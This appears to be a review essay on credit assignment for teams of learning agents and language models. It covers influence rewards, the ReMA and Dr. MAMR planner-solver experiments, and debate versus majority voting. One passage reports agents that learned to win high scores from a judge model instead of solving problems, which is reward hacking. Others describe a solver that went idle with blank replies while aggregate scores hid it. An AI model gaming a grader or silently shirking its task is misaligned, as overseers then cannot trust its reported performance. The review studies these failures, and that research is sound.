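Yu and colleagues change the measurement in two ways. They look several steps ahead, so an agent that gives way now can get credit when its teammate reaches a better position later. They also multiply the influence reward by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the team's advantage,

A = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where V is the reward the team can expect from a situation onwards. If things have just improved for the team, influence pays well, and if they have got worse, it pays little or nothing.

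Averaged over three StarCraft maps, the full method won 88.8% of battles. It won 84.4% without the check for benefit, 82.5% when it looked only one step ahead, and 75.6% with no influence reward. So the objection is correct, but in these battles rewarding influence without checking its benefit still worked a good deal better than not rewarding influence.

Looking further ahead won't help the goalkeeper, who may wait minutes for a shot. The best results came from looking three steps ahead. At ten steps, the model's errors had accumulated and the win rate fell to 68.2%, below that of the team with no influence reward. The check for benefit is also shared by the whole team, so an agent that gets in a teammate's way just as someone else scores would still be rewarded. Yu and colleagues say they don't intend the check to divide credit among individuals.

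A deeper problem with rare rewards is that, before the first win, the team has no basis for rating one situation above another. V is then roughly the same everywhere, so the check can't distinguish helpful influence from harmful. Sun and colleagues' alternative estimates which parts of the world affect the reward, such as whether an agent holds the key to a locked door, and steers exploration towards them. It has a similar limit because it learns these estimates from past rewards, so the agents must first open the door by some other means.

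Other researchers try to choose better effects to reward. *Intrinsic Motivation for Encouraging Synergistic Behavior* (Chitnis, Tulsiani and colleagues, 2020) rewards joint effects that a model can't predict by combining what each agent would do alone. This suits the two robot arms that have to lift together, and it gives no reward to an agent whose partner does all the work. *Credit Assignment and Efficient Exploration based on Influence Scope* picks a target situation for the team and assigns each agent the part it can influence. For teams of language models, *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* measures how much one step in a conversation influences the next.

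Cao and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach to LAIES. Their method estimates how much each agent's actions affect the team reward and encourages the most influential agents to explore more. In one StarCraft task, the fifth agent had the lowest weight. The weights differed by only about a tenth, so the effect may be slight, but the method gives the least encouragement to the agent that contributes least. If that agent could have improved with practice, giving it less encouragement would repeat the problem from the grid-world mazes, and a higher win rate could hide it.

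## A planner and a solver trained together on mathematics

Teams of language models can face the same rare rewards as the StarCraft units. A team working on a mathematics problem usually gets one reward at the end, based on whether its answer is right, however many messages its members exchanged. In *ReMA*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a team of two agents on such rewards. The planner decides how to approach the problem, and the solver does the detailed work. They expected two specialised agents to explore more efficiently than a single model that has to learn both skills at once.

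### How the two agents share a reward

In the simplest version of ReMA, the planner writes one plan and the solver writes one answer. The two are separate copies of the same model, and training alternates between them. The solver gains 1 point for a correct answer and loses 0.5 or 1 for a wrong one, depending on the answer's format. The planner's reward is the average correctness of the answers the solver produces from its plan. The planner loses 1 point if it writes a final answer itself, because otherwise it could do the solver's job as well.

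The longer version runs in turns, each a message from the planner followed by a reply from the solver. When the planner decides the work is done, it adds a marker that ends the run, and the solver then states the final answer. A single network now plays both roles, with a different standing instruction for each. The run scores 1 if the solver's last reply is correct and the planner closed the run properly. A blank reply from the solver halfway through does not lower the score as long as the final answer is right.

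With suitable limits on the number and length of turns, the team's accuracy on its training problems rose from about 55% to 70%. With other limits, the team either repeated itself endlessly or began returning empty responses after a few turns. Wan and colleagues attribute this mainly to sensitivity to the settings and suspect that a single final reward gives too little guidance over a long exchange.

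The planner can also stop contributing. In a separate experiment, it had to choose whether to break the problem into parts, rewrite it, or pass it on unchanged. A planner with about 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) soon learned to pass every problem on unchanged, which avoided the penalty for badly formatted plans. It resembles the clumsy second player in the mazes. A planner with 8 billion parameters learned to make more elaborate plans for harder problems.

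### A blank reply and a wrong answer

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues looked at what the two agents wrote to each other. One problem asked for the number of ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. Seven letters have 7! = 5040 orders, but E and L each occur twice and swapping identical letters changes nothing, so we divide by 2! for each pair and get 7!/(2!·2!) = 1260.

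The planner noticed only the repeated L and wrote 7!/2! = 2520. The solver returned a blank. The planner then ended the run, and the solver copied the planner's 2520 as the final answer. Anyone who checked only which agent delivered the answer would have credited the solver. In the transcript from the repaired team, the planner asks which letters repeat instead of calculating, and the solver finds both pairs.

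A single transcript can't show how common this is, so Zhang and colleagues measured how much each message influenced the next. They took a finished run, hid one agent's message by blocking the model's attention to it (attention is the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier text), and checked how much the probability of the next message changed. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 to the message that actually came next. If that drops to 0.1 when the previous message is hidden, the hidden message mattered a good deal, and if it stays at 0.5, the hidden message apparently didn't matter. Diligence rewards in StarCraft use a similar comparison, but this method needs no separate model of the game because the language model supplies the probabilities.

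During ReMA's training with a 7-billion-parameter model, the solver's influence rose slightly, then fell steadily to nearly zero, while the planner's influence grew. The team's reward collapsed to zero after about 150 training steps. A 3-billion-parameter team collapsed after only 20. Zhang and colleagues plausibly attribute the collapses to laziness, but a team can also fail for the reasons Wan and colleagues had already found.

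Low influence can have more than one cause. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a related measure and interpret a value near zero as a sign that the receiving agent is ignoring the message. So if the planner ignored a solver's careful corrections, that solver would look as inactive as one that sent blanks. The score also doesn't measure quality, since the planner's mistake over ELLIPSE was presumably very influential. The solver's blank replies make idleness the more convincing explanation for its low influence, at least in part.

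Sharing a network didn't prevent this, which is a little surprising because shared weights had stopped the laziness in the mazes, even when the network could distinguish the players. In ReMA, each role has its own standing instruction, so the network can identify its role and learn to write at length in one and nothing in the other.

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Zhang and colleagues report 75.0% accuracy for the untrained model and 74.4% for the trained team, a difference of three problems. Someone who saw only those scores would probably conclude that training hadn't helped, not that one agent had stopped contributing. The researchers also rewrote the agents' instructions, telling the planner to leave the calculation to the solver and the solver never to send empty or trivial replies, which brought the score to 75.6%. The corrected training method reached 78.4% in the same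 comparison and 78.6% in the paper's main results.

### Does dividing by the number of turns reward laziness?

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a detail of the learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, GRPO samples a group of attempts and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. The rescaled difference is the attempt's advantage. Training makes the messages in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

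ReMA's version averages over the turns in a run, so it divides each turn's update by T, the number of turns. Write Z for the raw update from a given turn and g = Z/T for the update after the division. For a short run and a long run, the theorem states that

|g(short)| / |g(long)| = (T(long) / T(short)) × (1/κ), where κ = |Z(long)| / |Z(short)|

When one run has 2 turns and the other has 6, the ratio is 3/κ. If the raw updates are equally large, κ is 1, and each turn of the short run changes the model three times as much as each turn of the long one. Each turn of the short run still changes the model more unless the long run's raw update is at least three times as large. The algebra is correct, but the proof leaves out two terms that keep training stable by limiting how far the model can move.

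According to Zhang and colleagues, this pushes the agents towards short runs, which tend to be lazy ones. In their data from the first 20 training steps, runs with blank or copied replies had fewer turns on average than the others.

The first part doesn't follow from the theorem, because a larger update can either encourage or discourage a run. Suppose both runs give the right answer and have an advantage of +1. Each turn of the short run gets a push of +1/2 and each turn of the long run gets +1/6, so training favours the short run. If both are wrong and have an advantage of −1, the pushes are −1/2 and −1/6, so training discourages the short run three times as strongly. The paper says the short run is penalized less in this case, which is the opposite of what its formula implies.

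The two cases cancel on average if short and long runs are equally likely to be right, because the average advantage of each kind is then zero and stays zero when divided by 2 or by 6. The factor adds noise to what the model learns from short runs, but doesn't consistently push it towards them.

Training favors short or long runs when one kind succeeds more often. Suppose half the runs are short, and short runs are right 60% of the time and long ones 50%. The group average is 55%, so before rescaling the average advantage is +0.05 for short runs and −0.05 for long ones. After dividing by the number of turns, T, each short turn gets about +0.025 and each long turn about −0.008. If the success rates are reversed, each short turn gets −0.025. The argument therefore holds only in part, in that 1/T gives each turn of a short run more weight, whether the advantage is positive or negative. Lazy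 runs will spread quickly if they happen to succeed more often early in training, and will die out quickly if they don't.

Lazy runs may well succeed more often at first. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models did worse when they received a task in instalments than when they received it all at once. A planner that solves the whole problem in its first message avoids that difficulty. But this explanation depends on both the accuracy of lazy runs and the division by T, and the theorem covers only the division.

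### Three repairs

The repaired system, Dr. MAMR, drops the 1/T factor, so every turn counts the same regardless of the run's length. A six-turn run therefore has three times the total weight of a two-turn run, whereas previously the two had equal weight.

The second change rewards influence. An influence score based on a single message is unreliable because it depends on the exact wording and on how that one run continued. Zhang and colleagues use a small language model to find messages that say nearly the same thing in different runs, and average their scores. "Count the repeated letters" and "see which letters occur twice" would probably fall into one group. They call the result Shapley-inspired, after a method from game theory that averages a player's contribution over all the teams it could join. Averaging over similar messages takes much less computation because it doesn't require running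 the smaller teams.

The third change lets the solver restart. It can output a restart marker, set aside its earlier replies, gather the planner's instructions and try again. To score a restart, the method hides the solver's earlier replies and checks whether the final answer becomes more or less probable. If it becomes more probable, the restart earns +1 when the answer is right, because the old replies were hindering the solver, and −1 when the answer is wrong. The signs reverse if the answer becomes less probable.

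The advantage for each step becomes

A(step) = A(outcome) + 0.1 × C + 0.1 × R

where C is the influence score and R is the restart score, both rescaled to be comparable with the first term.

As written, the preprint's definition of C would reward messages for having no effect. The score is the log-probability of the next message with the earlier one hidden, minus the log-probability with it visible. In the example above, that is ln 0.1 − ln 0.5, or about −1.6, for a message that mattered, and 0 for one that didn't. The later rescaling keeps the order of the scores, and C enters the formula with a plus sign, so an influential message is still rewarded less than an irrelevant one.

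The restart score uses the same subtraction, but its sign is correct there because a restart should earn credit when hiding the old text helps. Most likely, the terms of the influence formula are reversed in the paper but correctly ordered in the code. The influence of both agents rose during Dr. MAMR's training, which would be odd if the method had been penalizing influence. Anyone who implements the method from the printed formula should flip the sign.

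To see what each repair contributed, Zhang and colleagues trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter team, each missing one repair. They tested the teams on problems from two American competitions (AIME24 and AMC23), the Chinese university entrance exam, and mathematical olympiads.

| Version | AIME24 (%) | AMC23 (%) | Gaokao2023en (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three repairs | 20.00 | 62.50 | 65.20 | 52.34 |
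| 1/T factor put back | 13.33 | 55.00 | 63.64 | 47.85 |
| No influence scores | 13.33 | 52.50 | 63.38 | 45.31 |
| No restarts | 16.67 | 57.50 | 63.90 | 50.58 |

Every removal lowers every score. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the drop from 20.00 to 13.33 is two problems. The losses on the much larger OlympiadBench are better evidence. Putting 1/T back lowers accuracy there by 4.5 points, and removing the influence scores lowers it by 7.0, so both changes seem to matter, even though the theorem doesn't fully explain why dropping 1/T helps. The table gives only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the solver became inactive again in the weaker versions.

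Restarts matter least, and the example meant to show their value is unconvincing. The solver had to find where two parabolas meet a circle. It found four correct points, restarted, and found the same four points again.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a more obvious remedy, using a separate model trained to judge mathematical reasoning to score every turn. The team of agents collapsed after 30 training steps. Zhang and colleagues think the agents learned to get high scores from the judge instead of solving the problems, a failure known as reward hacking.

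### Is the repaired team better than one model?

The natural check on a team like this is a solo baseline, the score of one agent doing the whole task alone. Zhang and colleagues trained a single model with GRPO and compared its average accuracy on seven mathematics tests with the team's.

| Model size | One agent (%) | ReMA team (%) | Repaired team (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.70 | 42.62 | 48.07 |
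| 7 billion | 55.08 | 51.97 | 58.43 |
| 14 billion | 58.05 | 57.24 | 62.49 |

The lazy team did not beat one agent at any size, so this isn't quite a case of a high score hiding an idle agent. Its accuracy looked respectable only without the single model's score for comparison. The team scored about three points lower than a single trained model at the two smaller sizes, which suggests that the passivity did some harm. If the planner had simply taken over the solver's job, we might expect the team to score about as well as the single model.

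Wan and colleagues had reported the opposite for the same 7-billion-parameter model. In their results, ReMA averaged 53.09% across seven tests, and a single agent trained by reinforcement learning averaged 50.48%. ReMA's lead comes entirely from the two smallest tests, where it solved four more of the 30 AIME24 problems and three more of the 40 AMC23 problems. On the other five tests, it was about half a point behind on average.

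The two papers' figures are also less independent than they look. Four of the seven 7-billion-parameter ReMA scores in Zhang and colleagues' table match, to two decimal places, scores that Wan and colleagues published earlier: 74.40 on MATH500, 90.60, 57.92 and 34.93. A new training run would be unlikely to reproduce all four, so they were probably carried over. Wan and colleagues reported them for the version of ReMA in which each agent speaks once. T is always 1 in that version, so dividing by T can't cause laziness. Wan and colleagues also trained that version on a different set of problems from the one Zhang and colleagues used for their other systems.

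So the 74.4% on MATH500 is weak evidence about a lazy multi-turn team, and part of the three-point gap at 7 billion parameters may come from the training problems. The comparisons at 3 and 14 billion parameters don't have this overlap, because Wan and colleagues didn't publish results for those models. ReMA also trailed the single agent at those sizes, by 3.1 and 0.8 points.

The repaired team's lead over a single agent is more consistent. At 7 billion parameters, the team was ahead on all seven tests. But some of the lead may come from extra training that the single agent apparently lacked. To teach the solver to restart, Zhang and colleagues first trained it on example conversations in which GPT-4o, a much stronger model, had inserted faulty reasoning followed by a restart.

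All of these models are small and belong to the Qwen2.5 family, which was released in September 2024 and is old by late 2026. Zhang and colleagues found that the repairs produced larger gains in models that followed instructions better, but it is not known whether a much stronger solver would also come to contribute less.

### What other training experiments found in 2026

There is little later work, and it supports the general worry about shared rewards more than it supports this particular account of the solver. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit when training language models, counts 56 main methods, four of them for teams.

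Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, trained a similar pair, but worried about the first agent instead of the second. A "thinker" writes out some reasoning and a solver then gives the answer. To find out what the thinker added, the method also has the solver answer the problem alone, and credits the thinker with

Δ = reward with the thinker − reward without it

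If the solver is right with or without the thinker's help, Δ is 0 and the thinker earns nothing, whereas a shared reward would have given it full credit.

The results are mixed. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the team trained with the new credit scored 77.6% on MATH500, compared with 75.4% for the team trained with a shared reward. On AMC23, the shared reward did better, with 57.5% against 45.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the new method used more computation. Li and colleagues observe that a shared reward stays competitive where the solver can already solve many problems from the question alone.

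They also removed the thinker after training. MATH500 accuracy fell by 4.6 points with the smallest model they tested this way, and by 1.4 and 1.6 points with two larger ones. The best of these teams scored 77.6% with its thinker and 76.0% without, so a reader who saw only the first score could hardly tell how little the thinker contributed. These teams had trained with the new credit, so the test doesn't show how much a thinker contributes after training on a shared reward.

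Chen and colleagues measure the value of a message more directly. Their method, C3, returns to the point where an agent wrote a message, samples several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the problem after each one. Suppose the solver in the ELLIPSE problem produces four candidate replies, three of them blank and one that counts the letters, and the team finishes the problem four times from each. If the useful reply leads to 1260 in three of its four runs and the blanks never do, it scores 0.75 and each blank scores 0. C3 then subtracts the average score of the other three replies from each reply's score. The useful one gets 0.75 − 0 = +0.75, and each blank gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

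Unlike ReMA's reward, this would directly discourage a blank reply. It also scores a message by its effect on the final result, so it wouldn't reward a message for being influential but wrong. But the alternatives come from the agent's current behavior. If all four replies were blank, they would have the same expected value, and C3 would have no difference to reward. It should therefore work best before an agent has stopped contributing entirely.

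In a two-agent team, C3 scored 8.28 points higher on MATH500, averaged over five training runs, than a method that gives every message in a run the same credit. This is stronger evidence for dividing the credit than the single runs of Li and colleagues, although it doesn't show that the agents in the weaker team were lazy. The extra runs also take more computation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* notes that the amount grows with the length of the exchange and the number of messages.

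*From Reasoning to Agentic* describes another system, Dr. MAS, whose developers blame unstable training on a different averaging step, which compares all agents' rewards with one common baseline. Dividing the credit doesn't always help, though. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents each describe one region of a medical image, and another agent combines their text into a report. Crediting each regional agent with the difference its text made gave slightly worse reports than one shared reward. The paper attributes this to noisy individual credits and a short, tightly structured process. Each regional agent has its own fixed job, whereas ReMA's planner could do the solver's work itself.

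## Debating teams compared with a plain vote

Many teams of language models have never trained together and have no separate roles. Several copies of a model work on the same question, which any of them could answer alone. Multi-agent debate is the best-known way to run such a team. Each agent answers independently, then reads the other agents' answers and reasoning and revises its own answer. After a fixed number of rounds, the team takes a majority vote, adopting the most common final answer.

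Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the usual version of debate in 2023 and reported that it improved reasoning and factual accuracy. Other researchers added roles, judges and sparser networks, and several reported that debate did better than voting alone. Researchers hoped that an agent that had made a mistake would see the correct working in a teammate's answer and fix its own.

A debating team may benefit both from having several agents answer and from having them discuss their answers. A majority vote on the agents' first answers keeps only the first benefit. If that vote scores as well as the debate, the discussion has added nothing to the team score, even if the transcript looks thoughtful.

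### What the discussion added

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate with a plain vote in *Debate or Vote*, using five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. The questions covered arithmetic, school mathematics (GSM8K), medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and judging which of two replies was more helpful and less harmful. The table gives the average accuracy for two models.

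| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama 3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.05 | 62.03 |
| Vote without discussion | 76.91 | 72.42 |
| Debate, 2 rounds | 73.77 | 69.29 |
| Debate, 3 rounds | 71.12 | 67.88 |
| Debate, 5 rounds | 70.50 | 67.61 |

Voting improved on a single agent by 4.9 points with Qwen and 10.4 with Llama. Two rounds of discussion then lowered the score by about 3 points with either model, and longer discussions lowered it further. Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for most of the gains usually credited to debate. With Qwen, three-round and five-round debates scored slightly below a single agent on average, although the paper says that debate consistently beats a single agent.

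Arithmetic has a large effect on these averages. With Qwen, the vote got 99 of the 100 arithmetic questions right and the two-round debate got 76. Without arithmetic, the two methods are nearly equal for Qwen (73.2% for voting and 73.4% for debate), while voting still leads by 2.5 points for Llama. Debate did better on some benchmarks, such as common sense with Qwen, where it got 8 more of the 300 questions right. Overall, debate greatly reduced accuracy on arithmetic and made little difference on most of the other benchmarks.

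A larger Qwen model and a team of three GPT-4 agents gave similar results, with voting and debate usually within about a point of each other. Giving the agents different personas, such as a doctor and a programmer, helped debate on the medical questions, where it scored 84.2% against 82.4% for voting. But on GSM8K, a team with personas scored 80.3% after debating and 93.7% by voting.

Some of debate's gains in earlier papers may have come from how researchers extracted the final answer from each agent's text. With Du and colleagues' extraction method, a two-round debate scored 75.3% on GSM8K and voting scored 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. The earlier method sometimes missed a correct answer in the text and marked it wrong, so a debate could look better just because its later answers were easier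 to extract.

### Why the average belief stays the same

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They model an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The chance that the agent gives an answer is that answer's share of the counts. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's count for every agent that gave it, including itself. If *n* agents answered and *k* of them were right, the new belief in the right answer is

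p(next) = (count for the right answer + k) / (total count + n)

Suppose three identical agents each start with 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. One round can go in four ways.

| Right answers out of 3 | Chance | Belief in the right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
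| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

The average belief, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 60%, which is where the agents started. On average 1.8 of the three answers are right, and (3 + 1.8)/8 = 0.6. The new answers arrive in the same proportions as the old counts, so they don't shift the average. This makes the process a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. A particular debate may well move towards the truth or away from it, but these movements cancel out on average.

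The theorem is about an individual agent's belief, and a vote can behave a little differently. In this example, a vote is right 64.8% of the time on the first answers and 64.2% after one round of discussion. If the agents start with a 40% belief in the right answer, the vote instead improves from 35.2% to 35.8%. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates the result when it describes it as a proof that debate cannot beat majority voting in expectation. But the changes are tiny, so the model still gives little reason to add a discussion.

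The proof requires each agent to have, on average, the same belief as the agents it reads. This holds if all the agents start out identical and everyone reads everyone. It can fail if three agents form a line and the two at the ends read only the one in the middle. Choi and colleagues found that accuracy stayed roughly level from round to round even in a sparser network where the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

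The proof also makes a more important assumption, that agents only count answers, so a careful derivation and a careless guess each add 1. Debate was supposed to help because agents could tell the two apart. The proof assumes they can't, so we need experiments to find out whether this is true of real agents.

Choi and colleagues plotted the agents' average accuracy over five rounds and described the lines as essentially flat, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The plot also seems to leave out the largest change, because it starts at round 1 and the paper's notation assigns the independent answers to round 0. Qwen's accuracy at round 1 was 54.0% on arithmetic and 77.4% on GSM8K, while single agents scored 81.4% and 87.1%. If the numbering is consistent, the first exchange made the agents much worse at both, which the martingale doesn't predict either.

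### Making the discussion favour right answers

According to the model, debate could improve if right answers had more influence than wrong ones. To test how much this could achieve, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to lock an agent's answer as soon as it was right. With five rounds of debate, accuracy on formal logic rose from 50% to 68%. Nobody can do this on a real task, because it requires knowing the answers.

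They therefore tried using the majority's answer in place of the correct one. In one version, an agent that agreed with the majority kept its answer. In another, each agent had a 30% chance of copying the majority's answer. Both versions raised the average for two-round debates from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still slightly below the 76.9% for a plain vote.

Zhu and colleagues give confident answers more weight. In the three-agent example, suppose each right answer adds 2 counts because the agent giving it is confident, and each wrong answer adds 1. The average belief after one round is then about 66%, up from 60%. This works only if confident agents are more likely to be right, so Zhu and colleagues trained the agents to state their confidence accurately and to use other agents' confidence when revising.

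With Qwen2.5-7B, the trained agents' debate beat an ordinary vote on all eight reported test sets, by 0.2 to 3.9 points. The comparison doesn't include a vote among the trained agents, so some of the gain may come from the training rather than the discussion. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes a related approach that trains each agent to judge the debate privately, so that its belief tends to move towards the right answer.

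*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat majority voting under certain conditions. The two proofs can reach different conclusions because they start from different assumptions.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the counting assumption in *When Debate Helps*. They took agents' reasoning from earlier debates, removed every stated answer, and showed it to another agent. Correct reasoning made the right answer more probable than equally long incorrect reasoning did. This held for both models they tested, on science questions and on a broader set of subjects. Those agents were therefore responding to the content of an argument, not just to how many agents agreed with it.

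Whether that ability improves the team score depends on the answers the agents start with. Suppose a vote gets 70 of 100 questions right, and on another 10 at least one agent has the right answer but is outvoted. If a discussion corrects 4 of those 10, finds the answer to 1 of the remaining 20 and gets 2 of the original 70 wrong, the team gains 4 + 1 − 2 = 3 questions. If the agents all make the same mistakes, there are few outvoted right answers to recover.

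In Zhao and colleagues' main comparison, which matched computing budgets, ordinary debate scored 74.8% with Qwen3-4B and voting scored 71.6%. Most of that lead comes from 60 questions on moral judgement, where debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Without them, the lead falls from 3.2 points to 0.8. With a second model, OLMo-3-7B, debate led by 1.9 points, and the moral questions did not contribute to that lead.

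Zhao and colleagues found somewhat better evidence for discussion in a further control, which applied the same final judging step to the first answers and to the answers after each round. Accuracy, averaged over four kinds of team and five benchmarks, was 76.5% with no discussion and 78.5% after three rounds. They don't conclude that debate is generally better than voting, and debate made all four OLMo teams worse on a set of competition mathematics problems.

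### How many opinions do thirty agents hold?

Voting works best when agents make different mistakes. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Blaž Bertalanič and Carolina Fortuna try to measure how many independent opinions a team really has. (They named the effect after Ringelmann's study of men pulling loads.) Their starting point is a standard formula from survey research,

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

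where N is the number of agents, ρ is the correlation between any two of them, and N_eff is the effective team size. Averaging N correlated votes reduces random error only as much as averaging N_eff independent ones.

For 30 agents with a correlation of ρ = 0.85, the formula gives N_eff = 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.85) = 30 / 25.65, or about 1.2, compared with 30 if the agents were uncorrelated. The average of all 30 is therefore only slightly more reliable than one agent's answer. Adding more agents barely helps, because N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.2 here.

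Correlation may also change as a team grows, so Bertalanič and Fortuna fit the curve

ρ = c × N^(−β)

to each type of team. The number *c* sets the overall level of correlation, and β describes how fast correlation falls as agents join.

If β is 0, correlation stays the same as the team grows, and the effective team size cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, extra agents keep increasing the effective size, but by less and less. With c = 0.34 and β = 0.25, a team of 15 is equivalent to about 4.4 independent opinions and a team of 30 to about 5.8. If β is 1 or more, the effective size grows in proportion to the team, but none of the 44 fits in the paper had a β that high.

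Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the curve to teams of two, three and five agents, and it predicted the effective size of teams of up to 30 with an average error of about 5% to 12%, depending on the model. A simpler curve with constant correlation was nearly as accurate, with errors of about 7% to 14%.

### Debate against a second look and irrelevant text

The main experiments tested teams of 1 to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B on three benchmarks. GSM-Hard has word problems with numerical answers, MMLU-Hard has difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and logic, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Each agent answered once independently and then revised its answer twice.

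In the debate condition, each agent read every teammate's answer to the same question. In the self-correction condition, it read only its own previous answer, presented as if it came from a teammate. In the irrelevant-text control, it read answers to unrelated questions, with about as much text as in a debate. This control separates the effect of useful information from the effect of receiving a long message and being told to reconsider.

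The table gives the measured effective size of teams of 30 after the last round.

| Task | Debate | Self-correction | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | 1.79 | 6.10 | 6.44 |
| MMLU-Hard | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.37 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.76 |

On GSM-Hard, debating teams ended with fewer than two effective opinions, while teams that couldn't see their teammates' answers kept about six. The fitted curve for debate had a hard ceiling, while the curves for the other teams grew slowly. Llama and Ministral teams showed the same pattern.

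After reading irrelevant text, agents gave answers on GSM-Hard that varied about as widely as they did after self-correction, and the result was the same with a larger Qwen model. Bertalanič and Fortuna infer that the gains people attribute to debate come from reconsidering an answer, and that teammates' messages add nothing.

Their accuracy figures, which compare debate with self-correction, support the first part of that claim. On GSM-Hard, a team of 30 was right 28.2% of the time after self-correction and 26.4% after debate. On the other two tasks, the methods were within a percentage point of each other. Debating agents read roughly ten times as much text for about the same accuracy.

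These results also complicate the comparison with voting. On GSM-Hard, a vote on the first answers was right only about 10% of the time, however many agents took part. Debate beat the vote by 16 points, but self-correction gained 18, so the result isn't strong evidence for discussion. Debate gives agents another attempt as well as other agents' opinions, so a fair test needs a condition with only the extra attempt. Zhao and colleagues' round-by-round control lacked this condition, so their gain of about 2 points could also come partly from reconsidering.

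The improvement on GSM-Hard may be partly due to the prompts, which told agents to give the answer first and a short explanation afterwards. Agents therefore committed to an answer before writing out any working. A second attempt may help less when agents can reason at length from the start.

### Agreement without copying

On MMLU-Hard, the 30 agents agreed on about 97% of pairwise comparisons before they had read each other's answers, and on 94% after the debate. Their agreement therefore can't have come from the discussion, which slightly reduced it. The team's effective size of 1.12 doesn't mean that one agent was thinking and 29 were copying.

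Agents can agree just because they are right. If two agents each get 90% of questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 81% of questions, so they agree at least that often. Treating 0.81 as ρ would give 30 such agents an effective size of only 1.2, even though none of them copied another. This matters most for strong models. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-8B got 87% of MMLU-Hard right alone, and a team of five had an effective size of 1.02 after debating. Bertalanič and Fortuna think the model's stronger reasoning makes it conform more, but many of the agents would have agreed anyway because they were right.

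The smaller Qwen model got about 56% of MMLU-Hard right, so correct answers only partly explain why its copies agreed. They also gave the same wrong answers. The copies ran on the same weights, and the researchers used a fairly low setting for randomness. Most of these agents were redundant, in the sense used earlier, before the debate began.

The paper is inconsistent about whether independent samples are correlated. It states that they have zero correlation "by construction", so 30 of them should count as 30. But when Bertalanič and Fortuna fit their curve to the first answers, which the agents wrote independently, they get c = 0.93 on MMLU-Hard, 0.86 on GPQA Diamond and 0.43 on GSM-Hard, all well above zero.

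"Independent" can mean that copies of a model don't affect each other's answers to a given question, or that their results are uncorrelated across many questions. Copies that sample their answers separately are independent in the first sense, but they tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Suppose a model always solves 60 of 100 questions and always fails the other 40. Its copies' results are perfectly correlated across the 100 questions, although the copies never communicate. A vote among them would be no better than a single answer, so the second sense matters for voting.

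The effective sizes in the table also measure something slightly different from the formula. Bertalanič and Fortuna calculate them from the spread of the answers, as 2^H, where H is the entropy of the answers in bits. The result is 1 if every agent gives the same answer and 2 if the team splits evenly between two answers. With four options it can never exceed 4, even if 30 agents guess at random, so the multiple-choice tasks were certain to show some ceiling.

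GSM-Hard has the opposite problem, because there are endless possible wrong answers. Six different answers don't help much if five of them are wrong. Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured how strongly agents' successes and failures were correlated, ignoring which wrong answer each gave. For teams of 30, the correlation was 0.91 after debate and 0.69 after self-correction. The formula then gives effective sizes of about 1.1 and 1.4. By this measure, effective size has a hard ceiling in every condition, and most of the gap between 1.8 and 6 disappears.

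There is good evidence that debate makes agents follow one another. On GSM-Hard, pairwise agreement was 51% before revision, 78% after debate, and 42% after self-correction. Debating teams agreed unanimously on a wrong answer for 26% of the problems, compared with 3% for self-correcting teams, a difference that more right answers can't explain.

When Bertalanič and Fortuna adjusted for how hard each MMLU-Hard question had been in the first round, the remaining correlation between agents was 0.74 after debate, 0.33 after self-correction and 0.04 after irrelevant text. This is the paper's best evidence that, on multiple-choice questions, reading teammates' answers itself makes agents' answers more dependent on each other, even though the total amount of agreement hardly changed.

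Letting agents read fewer teammates slows this down but doesn't remove it. In the paper's model, agreement depends on the number of teammates read per round multiplied by the number of rounds, so reading four teammates for three rounds should have about the same effect as reading two for six. On GSM-Hard with ten agents, combinations with a product of 12 ended with agreement between 66% and 69%. The rule was less accurate for debates with a single round of revision.

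### Mixing model families

If copies of one model make the same mistakes, the obvious remedy is to use different models. Bertalanič and Fortuna put equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents in teams of up to 30. After debate, the mixed team had a larger effective size than an all-Qwen team: 1.34 versus 1.12 on MMLU-Hard, 2.25 versus 1.79 on GSM-Hard, and 1.27 versus 1.15 on GPQA Diamond. They conclude that, of the methods they tested, only mixing model families raises the ceiling.

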